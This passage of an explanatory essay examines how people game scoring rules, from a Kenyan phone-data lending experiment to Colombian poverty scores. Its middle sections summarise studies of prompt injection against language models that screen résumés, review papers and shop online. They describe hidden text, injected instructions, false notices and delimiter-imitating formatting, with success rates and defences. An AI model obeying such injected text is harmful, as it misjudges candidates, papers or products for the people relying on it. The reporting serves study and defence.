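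| Text sent or received, 6pm to 10pm | 0.057 | not used | −0.12 |

High earners made more calls and sent fewer texts. The strategy-robust rule keeps most of the weight on calls, cuts the weight on texts sent by nearly three quarters, and drops texts received. It keeps some features that are easy to manipulate, because a feature that people can partly fake still carries some information.

### What disclosure cost

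In the final eight weeks, the app offered participants challenges, one of which paid up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it classified them as high earners. Other challenges rewarded people for appearing intelligent, married or good with technology. The team randomly assigned each person a target, a rule (standard or strategy-robust), and either secrecy or full disclosure. Everyone learned the target and the possible reward, and people given full disclosure also saw the formula in plain words and a calculator with sliders that showed what different behaviour would earn.

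When people knew the target but not the rule, 61% of the estimated changes across all the challenges went in the wrong direction. For example, those trying to look like high earners made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, though neither change was statistically significant. When the rule was disclosed, 75% of the estimated changes went in the direction it rewarded, although only 17% of all the estimated changes were both in that direction and statistically significant.

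The team measured each rule's root mean squared error, which is the typical gap between what people received under the rule and what they should have received, with large gaps given extra weight.

| Rule | Error when secret | Error when disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points). The reported increase for the strategy-robust rule was 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points). The true increases could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 34% for the standard rule and 1% to 18% for the robust one, so the experiment gives stronger evidence that disclosure raises error than of the size of the increase.

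The 9.3% figure compares the disclosed strategy-robust rule with the secret standard rule. This is the right comparison for a lender that keeps a standard rule secret and is considering publishing a strategy-robust one. The strategy-robust rule's error was about 11% higher when the rule was disclosed than when it was secret.

When both rules were public, the strategy-robust rule had an 11% lower error, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). When both were secret, its error was 2% lower, which could easily be chance. For the income challenge alone, with fewer than 100 observations for each disclosed rule, the data weren't enough to show which rule did better.

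These percentages changed as the team revised its analysis. The 2020 draft reported 23% for the standard rule and about 8% for the strategy-robust one, while *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023) reported 17% and 6%. The American Economic Review now lists the paper as forthcoming. The errors in the August 2026 appendix match those in the October 2025 manuscript, so the figures of 23% and 9.3% still hold.

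An analysis in the appendix excludes participants who had already had practice because they had earned money in earlier weeks for the same behaviours that a rule later used. The strategy-robust rule still did better, but the standard rule's error was $5.12 when secret and $4.68 when disclosed, so disclosure no longer appears to do any harm. The secret figure has a standard error of $0.45, more than five times as large as in the full sample, so this is weak evidence that disclosure is harmless. But the 23% figure does depend on which participants the analysis includes.

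### How well the cost model predicted behaviour

After the experiment, the team used its final cost estimates to calculate the model's predicted error for each rule and compared it with the actual error. For the disclosed strategy-robust rules, the predicted error was $4.02 and the actual error was $4.13. For the disclosed standard rules, the predicted error was $7.78, but the actual error was $4.64. People gamed the standard rules much less than the model predicted, possibly because many of them didn't work out their best response.

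The strategy-robust rules did better anyway. The researchers suggest the method works by avoiding rules that would be very easy to game, so it doesn't need exact costs. It does need a realistic spread in people's ability to game. When the researchers set that spread to zero, the cost model ranked the disclosed rules no better than a model that assumed no gaming.

A lender may not want to spend months paying people to send texts, so as a cheaper option the team asked 171 people, most of them online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to each payment. They generally overestimated how easy gaming would be, and their guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Even so, in a simulation of the disclosed income challenge, a rule fitted to these guesses had an error of $3.64, compared with $3.88 for a standard rule and $3.59 for one fitted to the measured costs.

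Banning the half of the features that were easiest to change did slightly better than the guesses, with an error of $3.60. For the reasoning test, all four approaches came within two cents of one another. On this evidence, most of the benefit comes from knowing roughly which features are easy to fake. But phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in either income or reasoning scores, so dropping features could not reduce accuracy much. In the home-loan data that Kireev and colleagues studied, removing the features that applicants could change reduced accuracy much more.

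### Small stakes and simple rules

The maximum reward was 1,000 shillings, but participants could influence only a small part of their payment. One income rule, as shown in the app, paid 200 shillings plus 5 for every 10 calls, minus 1 for every 10 texts and another 1 for every 10 evening texts, so ten extra calls earned five US cents. Given the estimated costs, someone with ordinary gaming ability who responded optimally would have raised her payment by about 5 shillings under the standard income rule and about 1 shilling under the strategy-robust rule. Disclosure therefore raised the income rule's error only slightly, from $3.55 to $3.68. The larger overall figure must come mostly from other challenges.

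In choosing those challenges, the team favoured targets for which the two methods produced clearly different rules, a criterion it added after registering its plan. It acknowledges that this tends to select rules that are more sensitive to manipulation. The 23% may therefore overstate the typical loss from disclosing a rule like these.

Other features of the experiment probably made gaming less common than it would be in real lending. Each challenge lasted less than a week, whereas the con man who studied a lender's approvals with 30 SIM cards had several months. The team also reassigned the rules at random every week, so a friend's tip might be about a different rule. Participants earned an average of just under $4 a week under the disclosed rules, close to the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time. Because they didn't have to repay it, a week's reward was worth more than one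 such loan, but a borrower who games her way to a higher credit limit may benefit for years.

Until the last week of the experiment, a coding error slightly distorted the team's estimate of the spread of gaming ability, and the cost estimates the team was using were not quite the best fit to the data. The team later calculated that the median strategy-robust rule in use still achieved 90% of the improvement that the corrected method would have predicted. Server failures also forced the team to discard one of the eight weeks. These problems don't seem large enough to reverse the main comparison.

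The experiment doesn't show whether brittleness affects gaming. Each rule was a weighted sum of at most three inputs, chosen from over 1,000, and the payment rose smoothly with the sum. Such a rule has no isolated regions of high payment to find and too few inputs for many tiny changes to add up, so nobody could have used an adversarial example against it. The losses arose because some inputs were easy to change, and easier for some people than for others. A neural network using all 1,000 features might have been easier to game, because more of its inputs would be easy to change, or harder, because the team couldn't have explained it on a phone screen. The Kenyan data can't distinguish these possibilities.

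### Companies that write for software

Observational evidence suggests that organisations adapt to automated readers too. American companies file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and investors increasingly use software to read them. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) used automated downloads of these reports to estimate how much of a company's readership was software. Companies that could expect more automated readers produced reports that were easier for software to process.

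Companies with many automated readers also changed their wording. In 2011 the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in financial writing, which gave software a simple way to score a report's tone. Those companies then cut back on the listed words more than on words that only a general-purpose dictionary counts as negative. Less bad news should have reduced both kinds of word, so the difference suggests that the companies were responding to the list.

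Cao and colleagues couldn't assign automated readers to companies at random, so companies with many such readers may differ from the rest in other ways that affect how they write. A change in vocabulary also doesn't show that any investor made a worse decision. Like the Kenyan participants, the writers changed an easily altered input once they could see how it counted. But they were adapting to a word list that people had written, and this didn't require a brittle model.

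## How far do language models that screen documents shift for text that adds nothing?

The rules in the Nairobi experiment used at most three inputs, and people could change those inputs only by changing how they used their phones. A large language model takes a whole document as input. An employer might give the model a job advertisement, instructions and a résumé, and ask for a score, a ranking or a verdict. The applicant chooses every word of the résumé, and any of those words can affect the reply.

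Adding words takes almost no effort, so a sentence is worth adding even if its likely effect on the model's reply is tiny. The deterrent is the chance that a person will read the page and think less of the applicant, but she can reduce that risk by hiding the text. For example, she can put words in the colour of the page, which a human reader can't see but software that extracts the file's text will pass on.

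### Praise, orders and lies

Suppose Grace applies for a job as a bookkeeper and adds a sentence of general praise for herself that gives the employer no new facts. If her score jumps, the model is brittle, because the praise has nothing to do with how well she can keep books.

Grace could instead add a line to her résumé telling the model to rank her highly. This is the classic form of prompt injection. It can work because the model receives the employer's instructions and the résumé as one stream of text and can't reliably tell which words come from whom. A model that ranks her higher because of this line also meets the definition of brittleness, since the line has nothing to do with bookkeeping. But the cause is different, because the model is following her instruction rather than misjudging her as it does when swayed by praise. A company could therefore make its model's judgements much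 more consistent without making it any less likely to follow instructions in a résumé.

If Grace claims a job she never held, a model that credits her for it isn't being brittle, because experience is relevant and a human recruiter might believe her too. Many researchers call this prompt injection when the claim is hidden, so a single figure for "prompt injection" can combine results for praise, instructions and false claims.

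### One added sentence among ten résumés

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of praise alone in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*. They wrote ten synthetic résumés for an IT support job and asked a model to rank them. They then added one sentence to one résumé and asked again, running each set-up 100 times with the résumés in random order. The added sentence either praised the candidate in general terms or ordered the model to favour her. Neither version mentioned a new qualification.

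In one pool, all ten candidates had five years' experience. In the other, five had ten years and five had five. The table shows the results for a résumé in the equal pool and for one with five years' experience in the mixed pool.

| Model | Added sentence | Equal pool: average places gained | Equal pool: how often it rose | Weaker résumé, mixed pool: average places gained | Weaker résumé, mixed pool: how often it rose |
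|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Praise | 4.2 | 86% | 3.0 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Order | 4.1 | 85% | 6.5 | 93% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Praise | 0.6 | 7% | 0.0 | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Order | 2.4 | 60% | 2.6 | 46% |

A résumé that starts in a random place among ten can gain at most 4.5 places on average, so DeepSeek-V3.2 put almost any résumé containing the sentence at or near the top. The moves in the equal pool are large partly because the model has to rank ten equivalent candidates, so a very small preference can decide the order.

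The mixed pool is a harder test, because the model has a good reason to put the weaker candidates last. Those who started in the bottom five places had an average rank of eighth, and an instruction to DeepSeek-V3.2 lifted them to about first or second. Praise worked less often there, and its effect was close to all or nothing. When it worked, the résumé must have risen by more than seven places on average to produce an overall gain of 3.0.

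GPT-4o-mini largely ignored praise but often followed orders, so a model that resists praise can still follow orders. Baxi and colleagues tested only GPT-4o-mini, which dates from 2024, and the newer DeepSeek-V3.2. They used one kind of job and a single measure of quality, and they caution that the sizes of the shifts may not carry over to other settings.

### When many applicants use the same trick

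Baxi and colleagues also added the sentence to several résumés at once, running each set-up 30 times. The gain shrank steadily as more résumés contained it. When DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked ten equal candidates, hardly anyone who used the sentence moved up once about eight of them were using it.

Some of this decline occurs because ten candidates share ten places, so one can rise only if another falls. Suppose a model always ranks résumés with the sentence above those without it and otherwise keeps its original order.

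| Résumés with the sentence, out of ten | Average places gained with it | Average places lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0 | – |

The actual decline was steeper than this. When eight of ten applicants used the sentence, the increase in users alone would still have left about two thirds of them better off, so DeepSeek-V3.2 must also have reacted less to the sentence when most résumés contained it.

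A trick that everyone uses leaves the ranking roughly where it began, which could reassure an employer. But Baxi and colleagues measured the gains against a pool in which nobody adds anything, and they didn't measure how far the candidates without the sentence fell. In the counting example, an honest applicant loses more places as more of her rivals cheat, so she has a growing reason to join in, even if the trick no longer lifts those who use it above their original rank.

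### How many real applicants do it

Real employers seem to be at the low-manipulation end of this curve. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 résumés held by hireEZ, a recruitment software company. They used simple rules to find text that was tiny or blended into its background, then had GPT-5 judge whether each hidden passage was an attempt to influence screening. They flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1%.

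They checked samples by hand and estimated that 86% of the flags were correct, which would lower the share to about 0.9%. They still regard 1% as a lower bound because the detector also misses cases. An inspection of 100 résumés that two detectors had cleared found no hidden text, but a sample that small can't rule out a miss rate of up to 3%. The true share could therefore be several times higher.

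Zhang and colleagues studied two collections of résumés, one of which goes back to 2019. In that collection, the share of flagged résumés stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. They suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of detection caused the fall, but they test neither idea. In the other collection, the number of manipulated résumés kept growing because total applications grew faster than the share fell.

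Over 90% of the hidden passages were lists of skills, invented experience or phrases from job advertisements, with no instructions to the model. Applicants were already hiding such text in 2019, before screening with language models was common, presumably to get past software that matches keywords. Most of this gaming therefore doesn't depend on a language model, brittle or not. Hidden instructions appeared in only about one résumé in 900 in the newer collection and one in 2,500 in the older one.

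The search covered only hidden text, so it would have missed applicants who praised themselves in visible text. It also doesn't show whether any of the manipulated résumés led to an interview.

### Whether the tricks work, and what defences cost

Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, tested the types of hidden text that Zhang and colleagues later found in use. They matched real LinkedIn profiles with real job postings, drew 150 pairs, and had models rate each candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match. They hid one of four things in the profile: keywords from the job posting, an invented job, an instruction to the model, or a false notice that the employer had relaxed its requirements. They counted an attack as successful if the candidate's rating went up. They put the text in four different places in the profile, and the table averages over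 these.

| Model | Keywords | Invented job | Order | False notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.4% | 99.6% | 82.6% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 93.7% | 97.1% | 92.3% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 9.1% | 16.6% | 20.6% | 38.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.6% | 40.0% | 12.6% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.3% | 19.2% | 8.1% | 50.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.5% | 28.9% | 39.0% | 33.0% |

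The newest models in the test were the easiest to manipulate when they answered with little reasoning. When GPT-5 mini reasoned at length, the success rate of every attack fell by more than half, and most fell by more than three quarters. Mu and colleagues speculate that OpenAI made GPT-5 easier to steer by training it to give helpful answers instead of refusals, but the GPT-5 mini results suggest that how long a model reasons matters at least as much.

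An instruction changed GPT-4o mini's rating in only 12.6% of cases, whereas it changed the model's ranking 60% of the time in Baxi and colleagues' pool of equal candidates. The wording and tasks differ, but one would also expect this gap if a slight preference can change a candidate's place in a ranking without lifting them into a higher category.

The attacks' success rates are hard to compare across models because a candidate who already has the top rating can't rise. Without any attack, a small DeepSeek model rated about a third of candidates as strong matches, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave that rating to 1.3%. These two models and a small Qwen model all gave the same rating on only 20.7% of 463 pairs. An applicant's chances may depend more on which model the employer uses than on any text she hides in her application.

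People also disagreed about who was a match. Three annotators with hiring experience rated 61 pairs and were unanimous on only 41% of them. To avoid borderline cases, Mu and colleagues looked at the pairs in which all three considered the candidate unsuitable. The models rejected 94.7% of these candidates without hidden text and 57.6% with it, but these figures come from only about 20 pairs.

The researchers tried two defences. One adds a line to the instructions telling the model to reject anyone who tries to cheat. The other retrains the model on ordinary text with stray instructions inserted, so that it learns to point these out. The table gives the average success of the four attacks and the share of honest candidates that the system accepted.

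| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Honest candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 46.2% |
| Warning in the instructions | 32.1% | 33.7% |
| Retraining | 26.8% | 35.9% |
| Both | 16.0% | 26.8% |

The strongest defence cut successful attacks by more than half, but the system then accepted about two fifths fewer honest candidates. Some of the newly rejected candidates may have deserved rejection, given how little the raters agreed. Even so, if an employer expects one applicant in a hundred to cheat, the defence would change many more decisions about honest applicants than about cheats.

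Another approach is to mark the résumé off as data and tell the model never to follow instructions inside it. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) reports that this stopped every attack on 104 synthetic documents, while filters that search for suspicious phrases still let 16.7% through. But the screener was Barach's simulation of a language model, and its rules treated text outside the marked area as instructions, so success was close to guaranteed. A real model might still follow an instruction inside the markers. Marking off the résumé also does nothing about praise or invented jobs, because they are part of the material that the model is supposed to judge.

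### Hidden instructions in research papers

Academic peer review has a similar weakness, since many researchers now use language models to help assess each other's papers before publication. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) cites a *Nature* survey in which more than half of researchers said they use AI tools in reviewing, often against the rules.

In July 2025 *Nikkei Asia* reported that some authors had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in preprints, which are papers posted online before or during review. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2026) describes finding 18 such papers by searching for typical phrases. Ten asked only for a positive review, three asked the model to recommend acceptance, and two asked for both. The other three supplied a template listing strengths to praise and trivial flaws to mention. *Local AI pre-screening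 for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) cites a count tracing such manuscripts to at least 14 institutions in eight countries.

Lin found all 18 papers on one preprint server, which computer scientists use heavily, and none on four others covering the social sciences, biology and medicine. He regards 18 as a minimum, because authors could hide text in the version they submit for review, which the public rarely sees, and remove it before posting the paper.

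One author planned to withdraw the manuscript, while another defended hiding the text as a trap for reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin rejects this defence because a trap could use any harmless instruction that leaves a trace, while all the hidden texts he found would have benefited the authors. He calls the practice questionable research conduct, and thinks some authors copied it from others, since many of the texts were nearly identical.

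Conferences responded in different ways. The International Conference on Learning Representations now treats hidden instructions as research misconduct. The International Conference on Machine Learning introduced a two-policy system for 2026 that lets reviewers use language models that protect privacy. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gave every paper at its 2026 conference an AI review without a score, alongside the human reviews. Authors would most want to inflate a score, so leaving it out removes that target, but a glowing summary could still influence the people who read it.

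### Why tests of AI reviewers disagree

Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, tested whether such instructions work. He had ten models each review the same 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024, using a copy of the conference's form, and told them that the conference accepts fewer than 25% of papers. He then began each paper with a short passage that either praised the paper and asked for high scores or disparaged it and asked for low ones. The table shows, for four of the models, the share of papers that received an acceptance score ("borderline accept" or higher). Human reviewers gave such scores 43% of the time.

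| Model | No added text | Favourable text | Hostile text | Share of rejections that favourable text reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 54% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 90% | 42% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14% | 17% | 13% | 3% |

Adding favourable text raised GPT-5 mini's promotion rate by 46 points. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's by only 6, to 100%, because Gemini already promoted 94% of papers without it. Hostile text, which no author would add, cut Gemini's rate from 94% to 0%. Gemini is therefore just as easy to control, although authors gain less by cheating with it.

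Llama 3.1 70B barely reacted to the added text, but Keuper found that 56% of its ratings were values that don't exist on the form. Two other models that barely reacted, from DeepSeek and Qwen, gave invalid ratings even more often. These models seem to ignore the author's instructions partly because they don't reliably follow the reviewer's either. A reviewer who wanted a usable form would probably choose one of the models that an author can influence.

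*Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) started with a much smaller test that gave the opposite result. The researchers hid one of the simple requests found in real preprints in two papers that ICLR had rejected, and asked GPT-4o to review each paper five times with the request and five times without. With the request, the average score out of ten rose from 8.3 to 8.7 for one paper and stayed at 8.0 for the other.

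The starting scores were so high that the request had little room to raise them, and two papers are too few to detect a small effect. But the request also told GPT-4o to leave out criticism, and it still listed weaknesses in every review. High starting scores can't explain that, so GPT-4o did resist this part of the request. Differences between the tests might also matter. Keuper put his text before the paper, while the original request appeared at the end, and his models were mostly newer than GPT-4o.

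Collu and colleagues then wrote stronger instructions that imitate the formatting a model uses to tell one message from another. These generally succeeded on GPT-4o across 26 rejected papers and also worked on another OpenAI model, o3. On Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, success depended heavily on using the right formatting, though combining several versions helped when the author didn't know which model the reviewer would use. The simple requests that authors had actually used were weaker or had no effect. Lin also found that a hidden request changed nothing when he explicitly asked the model for negative comments, so reviewers who ask for criticism may be partly protected.

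A high starting score may reflect a strong paper rather than a lenient model. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a test that also began with high scores for rejected papers, and suggests that the papers may have improved since rejection. Authors often revise rejected papers, and they tend to post only those they think are strong. This could apply to the two papers that Collu and colleagues used, since both were available as preprints. It can't explain the scores in Keuper's test, which used the versions originally submitted, so most of the models there were more lenient than the human reviewers.

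Li and colleagues avoided much of the problem by measuring the effect only on papers that a model had scored below 8 without hidden text. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 898 papers. They hid one instruction at the start of each paper in a font that shows human readers harmless words. The instruction raised low-scoring papers to acceptance level in a substantial fraction of cases, although the effect varied sharply between model families. This is the most recent large test, and it found that the weakness persists in models released in 2026.

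Those models also differ widely in their baseline scores. Llama 3.3 70B scored papers between 1.5 and 2.4 points higher than human reviewers did on a ten-point scale, depending on the conference, while GPT-5.4 scored them about half a point lower at ICLR. Authors have more to gain from cheating with a stricter model if they can steer it, so a conference that replaced a lenient AI reviewer with a strict one that was no harder to steer would increase the reward for hiding instructions.

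### Rewritten product descriptions

Sellers also write for language models, because some shoppers now ask an AI agent to choose products for them. Anyone can read the product descriptions, and rewriting them is ordinary marketing. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash acted as shoppers in a mock online store. The store had eight listings copied from Amazon for each of eight kinds of product, such as toothpaste and washing machines.

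Each shopping model made 200 choices for each kind of product, with the listings in random positions. The researchers then picked one listing at random from those that had sold at least once. They had another model rewrite its description to appeal to the shopping model, without inventing features or adding irrelevant keywords. The shopping model then repeated the 200 choices with the listings in the same positions.

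| Shopper | Average change in the chosen listing's market share (standard error) | Largest gain for one product |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2.7 points (1.3) | +15.4 points (toilet paper) |
| GPT-4.1 | +5.6 points (1.3) | +21.8 points (mousepad) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.8 points (1.4) | +23.6 points (iPhone cover) |

If all eight listings sold equally well, each would have a 12.5% share, so the largest gains are very large. But 18 of the 24 combinations of model and product showed no statistically significant change. A seller who rewrites one listing once will probably see no clear benefit, though the rewrite costs so little that the occasional large gain makes it worth trying on every product.

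The experiment doesn't establish how much of this is brittleness. The rewriting model had a list of the product's features, so the new description may have given the shopper true and useful information that the old one left out. If the rewrite only rephrased the same facts, a jump of 20 points is brittle behaviour. A clearer sign of brittleness is that the models' choices depended on a listing's position on the page, which has nothing to do with the product. Moving an otherwise identical listing from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to choose it. Telling the models to ignore position didn't remove the effect.

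All three shoppers are 2025 models, and the results may not apply to their successors. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top row, and sales moved between products. A seller who had tuned a description to the preview might have had to tune it again.

Only one seller changed its description at a time, so the gains could shrink if competitors changed theirs too, as the gains for résumés did. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated six sellers who all learned how much to tune their descriptions. The shopper was a formula, not a language model, and he calibrated it to published measurements of AI shoppers' biases. He measured how well buyers did by the quality of what they bought minus its price.

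When the store ranked products by quality, sellers' tuning of their product descriptions left buyers 9.6% better off than in a market with no tuning. In this model, better products earn higher profits, so their sellers can afford to tune more, and a heavily tuned description is a sign of quality. When the store also learned to sell the top positions to the highest bidders, buyers were 37.1% worse off.

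That assumption looks doubtful if a language model can rewrite a description for almost nothing. Sellers of poor products could then afford as much tuning as sellers of good ones, and a polished description would no longer help buyers tell the products apart.

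## Are simple rules harder to game?

An employer or lender worried by these problems has good reason to go back to a short written rule, like the points table on which Grace scored 56 and was turned down. But people and officials have also gamed the short rules that governments have used for decades to award benefits.

### The case for a short rule

The points table has only three inputs, so small changes don't add up to much. Grace can gain one point by working enough overtime to raise her pay by 5%, and another by waiting a month before applying, but she can't slightly change her number of missed repayments. Two extra points help only an applicant who already has 58 or 59. A learned score with 1,000 inputs can be much easier to game, because small shifts in many inputs add up.

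The table also limits how much any one input can raise an applicant's score. Income earns at most 40 points, so a payslip for $50,000 a month adds no more points than one for $4,000. A plain weighted sum has no such limit, so a single absurd value can outweigh everything else in the file.

The lender's staff can foresee most of the mistakes, too. An applicant can get any whole number of points from 0 to 40 for income and from 0 to 30 for time in the job, and 0, 10, 20 or 30 for the credit report, which makes 41 × 31 × 4 = 5,084 combinations. With a spreadsheet, one person could look through the approved ones in a day or two. They would find that an applicant with no income gets the loan if she has spent 30 months in an unpaid job and has never missed a repayment, since 0 + 30 + 30 = 60. A minimum income would close that gap. A model with several hundred inputs may have many such gaps, and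 nobody could inspect all its combinations.

Three documents are also easier to check than several hundred features. Björkegren and colleagues cite Niehaus and co-authors (2013), who found that adding poverty indicators to a welfare rule can worsen its targeting when the officials applying it are corrupt, because eligibility becomes harder to verify.

### A theorem about accuracy and sensitivity

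Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *A Fundamental Performance Limitation for Adversarial Classification*, express part of this case mathematically. They consider a decision that depends on a single number x, which comes from one of two groups, and assume the decision maker knows how x is distributed in each group. Any classifier is then a set of boundary points on a line where the decision switches from one group to the other. The simplest useful classifier has one boundary, an ordinary cut-off.

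Accuracy, A, is the probability of a correct decision. To define sensitivity, they imagine an opponent who can shift the groups themselves, for example by moving one group's average or widening its spread. If θ is the list of averages and spreads, sensitivity is

S = the largest of |∂A/∂θᵢ|,

which is the fastest rate at which accuracy changes when the opponent alters one number on the list.

The most accurate classifier assigns each x to whichever group is more likely to have produced it. By the theorem, under mild conditions, this classifier does not minimize S, so some small shift of its boundaries reduces S. Since accuracy was already at its maximum, the decision maker has to give up some of it to make the classifier less sensitive.

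The proof relies on accuracy being flat at its peak. Moving a boundary a small distance h from its most accurate position lowers accuracy in proportion to h² but changes sensitivity in proportion to h. A small move can therefore add robustness with almost no loss of accuracy, so a decision maker who expects interference shouldn't use the most accurate classifier.

Al Makdah and colleagues give an example with two equally common groups. Group A's values centre on 0 with a standard deviation of 9, and group B's centre on 9 with a standard deviation of 4. Group A is so spread out that it produces most of the very high values as well as most of the low ones, so the most accurate classifier needs two boundaries. The table compares that classifier with a less sensitive one that also has two boundaries, and with a single cut-off. Al Makdah and colleagues applied both attacks to the two-boundary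 classifiers. The figures for the single cut-off come from applying the same formulas to it.

| Classifier | Values assigned to B | Accuracy, no attack | Sensitivity | Accuracy when B's spread widens to 7 | Accuracy when both groups widen and their averages move closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 3.65 to 18.78 | 78.9% | 0.033 | 68.6% | 68.1% |
| Less sensitive | 1.83 to 20.60 | 77.7% | 0.020 | 69.5% | 69.4% |
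| Single cut-off | above 3.65 | 78.3% | 0.027 | 71.8% | 66.2% |

The single cut-off gives up half a point of accuracy but does best in the first attack, because B's new high values still fall on the correct side of it. It does worst in the other attack, because A also spreads out and more of its values cross the cut-off. So a simpler classifier can do better under attack, but that depends on what the opponent does, and the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

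The theorem also doesn't closely match Grace's situation. Its opponent is more like a saboteur than a borrower, because he can move whole groups in whatever direction hurts accuracy most, without spending any money or effort. With only one input, small changes to many inputs can't add up. The theorem requires a single number on the list to matter more than all the others, which isn't true of two equally common groups with the same spread, like the good and bad borrowers in the earlier example. For those groups, the most accurate cut-off is also less sensitive than any nearby one.

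The same paper also shows that when two groups have the same spread, moving their averages further apart raises accuracy and lowers sensitivity. If the averages are two standard deviations apart, the best cut-off is right 84% of the time, and shifting one group a tenth of a standard deviation toward the other lowers accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points. At four standard deviations apart, the cut-off is right 97.7% of the time, and the same shift lowers accuracy by about 0.3 points. This result may be more useful to a lender, because better inputs make a rule both more accurate and less sensitive, however many boundaries it has.

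### Simple models fail under attack too

The weighted sums of pixels that Szegedy, Goodfellow and their colleagues tested were about as fragile as neural networks. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow extended the attacks to decision trees in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016). A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether income is above $2,000, and each route through the questions ends in a decision. The attack looks for a nearby route that ends in a different decision and changes only the inputs that the two routes treat differently. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph showed how to find the smallest change that fools a collection of trees voting together in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2016). They found such collections very easy to fool on handwritten digits.

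These attack methods work on rules written by people as well as rules learned by a computer. An eligibility checklist is a decision tree that people wrote, and a points table is a weighted sum with caps. Applicants can read the thresholds, so they don't need an algorithm to game either one.

With few inputs, each one also has more influence on the score. Grace needs four more points. A forged payslip could add up to 18, a false letter from her employer up to 16, and an altered credit report up to 10, so any one forgery would be enough. In a score with 1,000 equally weighted inputs, forging one would barely change the total.

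Simple inputs aren't always the hardest to fake, either. In the Kenyan experiment, people could change how many texts they sent much more easily than how much their texting varied from day to day. A lender that drops complicated features to keep its rule readable may lose the ones that best resist gaming. But in the payments data of Kireev and colleagues, attackers succeeded far less often against a simple weighted sum than against a neural network designed for tables.

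### Colombia's poverty score

In the early 1990s the Colombian government set up a scoring system to decide which households should get subsidised health insurance. Interviewers went door to door with a questionnaire on housing, utilities, education and family circumstances, and a computer program turned the answers into a score from 0, the poorest, to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less qualified. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) studied the records of about 18 million urban residents from interviews between 1994 and 2003.

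Some time after July 1997, the government gave local officials the formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. If nobody was manipulating scores, there should have been about as many people just above 47 as just below it. Camacho and Conover found no clear gap up to 1998. From then on, the number of people dropped sharply at the cut-off, and the drop grew over the following years. They also calculated scores from national household surveys, whose answers had no effect on anyone's benefits, and found no gap at 47.

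They then looked for families in the same municipality and month with nearly identical answers, and found about 415,000 people with highly suspicious records. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in a 1993 national survey, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but all had a score of 31, the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor.

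About 2% of the records are suspicious, but this method would miss a family whose answers someone had altered individually. Björkegren and colleagues say the later published version of the study describes manipulation worth 7% of the national health and social security budget.

Most of this gaming seems to have come from officials rather than applicants. Camacho and Conover argue that local politicians lowered scores to win votes. The jump at 47 was larger in municipalities with closer mayoral elections, and there are signs that it was smaller where more people read newspapers or belonged to community organisations. Camacho and Conover also mention stories of families hiding belongings and borrowing children, and cite Bottia and colleagues (2008), who documented manipulation by individuals in the next poverty census.

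This wasn't a controlled experiment, and the public was learning that an interview alone didn't guarantee benefits around the same time that officials received the formula. Still, the timing and exact position of the jump are hard to explain without the published rule. An official who knows the formula needs to find only one set of answers that works and can then enter it thousands of times. A lender has the same weakness if its loan officers earn commission and type in the applicants' details.

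The simple formula also made the fraud easy to find. Camacho and Conover could recalculate every score from the recorded answers, and in four municipalities they found whole-number scores that the formula could not have produced, all of them below the cut-off.

### Indonesia's question about televisions

Colombian officials had the whole formula, but gaming can start with much less information. Indonesia also scores households to decide who gets benefits, but it keeps the formula secret. *The (lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the survey questions alone change what people report and buy.

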